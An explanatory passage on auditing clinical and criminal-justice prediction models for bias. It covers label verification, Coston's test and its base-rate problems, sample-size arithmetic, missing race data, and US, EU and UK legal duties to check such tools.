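A hospital that verifies outcomes for a sample of patients has to include some the model did not flag. Suppose the kidney model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients in group B. The hospital tests 200 of the flagged patients and finds 120 cases, which suggests about 600 among all 1,000. It also tests 600 of the 9,000 unflagged patients and finds 12 cases, which suggests about 180 more. The estimated true positive rate is 600 / 780, or 77%. If the hospital had tested only flagged patients, it could estimate that 60% of the flags were right but not how many cases the model missed.

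Because the estimate rests on only those 12 cases, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 280. That uncertainty alone would put the true positive rate between 68% and 88%. Testing more patients just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, would narrow the range, as long as the auditor weights the results to match the whole population. The people who verify the outcomes should not know what the model predicted. If many patients refuse the test, the problem of selective labels returns.

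Courts have a harder task because no test can show whether someone committed an undetected crime. But they can verify some labels, for example by checking whether a defendant who missed a hearing had fled or was in hospital.

When no label is trustworthy, an auditor can compare several proxies. For the kidney model, the auditor could compare its flags with diagnoses, later dialysis and deaths from kidney failure. Agreement among the proxies is convincing only if they have different sources of error. Diagnoses and prescriptions, for instance, both leave out people who never see a doctor. Disagreement is also useful, as with the cost-based care management score, which looked fair by cost but not by illness.

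Software can also search for suspicious labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) divide the images into several sets and predict the labels in each set with a model trained on the others. They then look for pixels where the model confidently disagrees with the label. For example, if the model gives pixels labelled as tumour an average tumour probability of 85%, a pixel labelled as healthy counts as a suspected error when its tumour probability is at least 85%. Comparing the groups shows whose labels contain more suspected errors, and whether annotators tended to draw the outlines too large or too small.

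The method is a good way to decide which images an expert should check first, but it can't replace the expert. As the paper acknowledges, a disagreement may be the model's mistake. The method can also miss errors, because bias in a dataset can't be detected from that dataset alone. If annotators drew every outline in one group too small, and group membership can be detected from the images, the model can learn to draw those outlines too small as well, and the method will find no disagreement.

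### Coston's test

Coston proposes a narrower check for cases where nobody can observe the target. It compares how well a model predicts outcomes it is allowed to predict, such as good grades, with how well it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race.

The auditor first uses part of the data to recalibrate the model's score separately for each outcome, so the same score gives one probability of good grades and another of being white. On the rest of the data, the auditor measures how far each person's two probabilities are from the truth. The model passes if its errors are larger for the forbidden outcome by more than chance would explain. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small. An auditor who tests several models or forbidden outcomes has to meet a stricter standard of significance, because each extra test adds another chance of passing by luck.

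Coston tried this on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race, which it predicted better than any of the permitted outcomes for 91% of applicants. A second version, trained adversarially to hide race, did not pass either.

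The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. If a score contained no information, recalibration would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, with a mean squared error of 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065. It would also give everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades, with an error of 0.25. By this measure, the useless score predicts race much better than grades. Coston recalibrates to remove the effect of base rates, but recalibration doesn't remove this effect. That may be why adversarial training made no difference to the result, although it cut the correlation between score and race from 0.39 to 0.10.

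There is still good reason to worry about the original model. A random white applicant scored higher than a random non-white applicant 89% of the time, while a random student with above-median first-year grades scored higher than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time. Comparing these figures, with a margin of error, would be a better version of the test because they don't depend on base rates. However, the dataset was missing some applicants, particularly non-white ones, which could affect both figures.

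For COMPAS, the permitted outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being black. The score failed for both, though only narrowly for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a required 0.025. The result for age is again partly due to base rates, since only about a fifth of the defendants were under 25. By the ranking measure, COMPAS separated people about equally well by later arrest (70%), age (69%) and race (68%).

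Even a clear pass would have settled little because, as Coston points out, the test can't show whether arrest is a good proxy for crime, and the data leave out detained defendants.

### How many people does an audit need?

With n people who truly have the outcome in each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two true positive rates is

margin = 1.96 × √[(TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A) + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B)) / n].

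Suppose the rates are 80% and 70%, and the auditor wants to know the gap to within 5 points. Then

n = (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 570.

That is 570 true cases in each group. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 11,400 patients per group to find them. Halving the margin would take four times as many patients.

Other comparisons need fewer people. If 40% of released defendants are arrested again, a court needs about 1,425 released defendants per group for the same precision. A hospital can compare false positive rates more easily because most patients are healthy. Measuring the gap between rates of 10% and 15% to within 5 points takes about 350 patients per group.

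A hospital with only 50 true cases in each group would have a margin of error of 17 points. If it measured a gap of 10 points against group B, the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points against B to 7 points in B's favour. The hospital would probably report "no significant difference", which many readers would take to mean that the model is fair.

Overlapping groups are smaller still. If black women over 65 make up 2% of a hospital's 20,000 patients, about 20 of those 400 women have the disease. The margin of error on their true positive rate alone would be about 20 percentage points. There are also many such groups. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, and testing each at the usual 5% level would produce two false alarms on average even if the model treated everyone alike.

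Hospitals can pool their data, or combine several years, if the model and the labels mean the same thing throughout. They can also choose in advance the few groups they have most reason to worry about. Statistical models that pull each small group's estimate towards the overall average reduce noise, but they can also hide a real problem in one group. Reading the files of patients the model missed sometimes helps more than any of these methods. Twenty cases are too few to estimate a true positive rate precisely, but they may be enough to show that a sensor was faulty.

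### When race is missing from the records

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Patients' own reports of their race are usually the best source, since a clerk may guess wrongly. Dropping everyone whose race is unknown is risky because the model may work worse for some of them, such as patients who arrive unconscious and can't fill in a form. It is safer to start by treating people with missing data as a separate group and comparing the model's errors for them with its errors for everyone else.

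Some auditors estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 80% in group A and 70% in group B, and 20% of the people assigned to each group actually belong to the other. If those mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured rates will be 78% and 72%, so a 10-point gap will appear to be 6 points. But the mistakes may well be related to the errors. A method that relies on addresses will tend to misclassify black people who live in mostly white areas, and they may get different medical care from other black patients. The measured gap could then be larger or smaller than the true one. Asking a random sample of patients about their race would show how often the estimates are wrong, and for whom.

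Hospitals can give this information to the auditor without giving it to the model.

### Who has to audit?

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI systems to paper flowcharts. The text in the Federal Register (2024) gives the old kidney formula with its race multiplier as an example. The rule excludes tools for billing or scheduling that don't affect clinical decisions.

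The rule gives hospitals, insurers and other users of these tools until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule sets no fairness criterion or sample size, and the government does not say how often users must assess a tool, according to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

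Basing the first duty on a tool's inputs is a weakness. The duty would cover the cost-based score because it used age and sex, even though the score's known bias was racial. A model that used only blood values and postcodes might fall outside the duty, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

The rule is still in force after two changes in the law. In October 2025 a federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, age, disability and other aspects of sex. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

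The second change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. But the Section 1557 rule takes its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations, according to the eCFR, the government's online code, so it is unclear whether a hospital is still liable for a tool that unintentionally harms one race. The rule still includes the duties to identify tools and reduce risks.

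A separate federal rule covers developers of certified health record software. HHS eased its certification requirements in October 2026, but made less sweeping changes than it had proposed (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). Hospitals can also demand test results by contract, and Runquist provides sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool.

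Section 1557 doesn't apply to courts. Some states have their own rules, such as a 2019 California law that requires agencies to validate their pretrial risk tools at least every three years.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to cause discrimination and take steps to prevent them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. High-risk systems include AI that helps judges interpret facts or law, AI that triages emergency patients, and many medical devices.

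Article 10 also addresses the problem of missing group data. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use this information only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the information, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

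These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Until then, Article 10 does not require most developers to audit for bias, though they can do so in preparation.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including NHS hospitals, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. A hospital that bought a diagnostic model without checking it for bias could face the same argument. NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, gives more detailed advice. In its evidence standards for digital products, it asks companies to show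 how they have considered health inequalities and reduced bias, but these standards are not legally binding.

There appears to be no published figure for how many US hospitals meet the Section 1557 duties. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the government's enforcement plans less clear.

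In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals said they used predictive models, and 44% of those said they had tested them for bias on their own patients. A hospital that had tested its model against biased diagnoses could still have answered yes.
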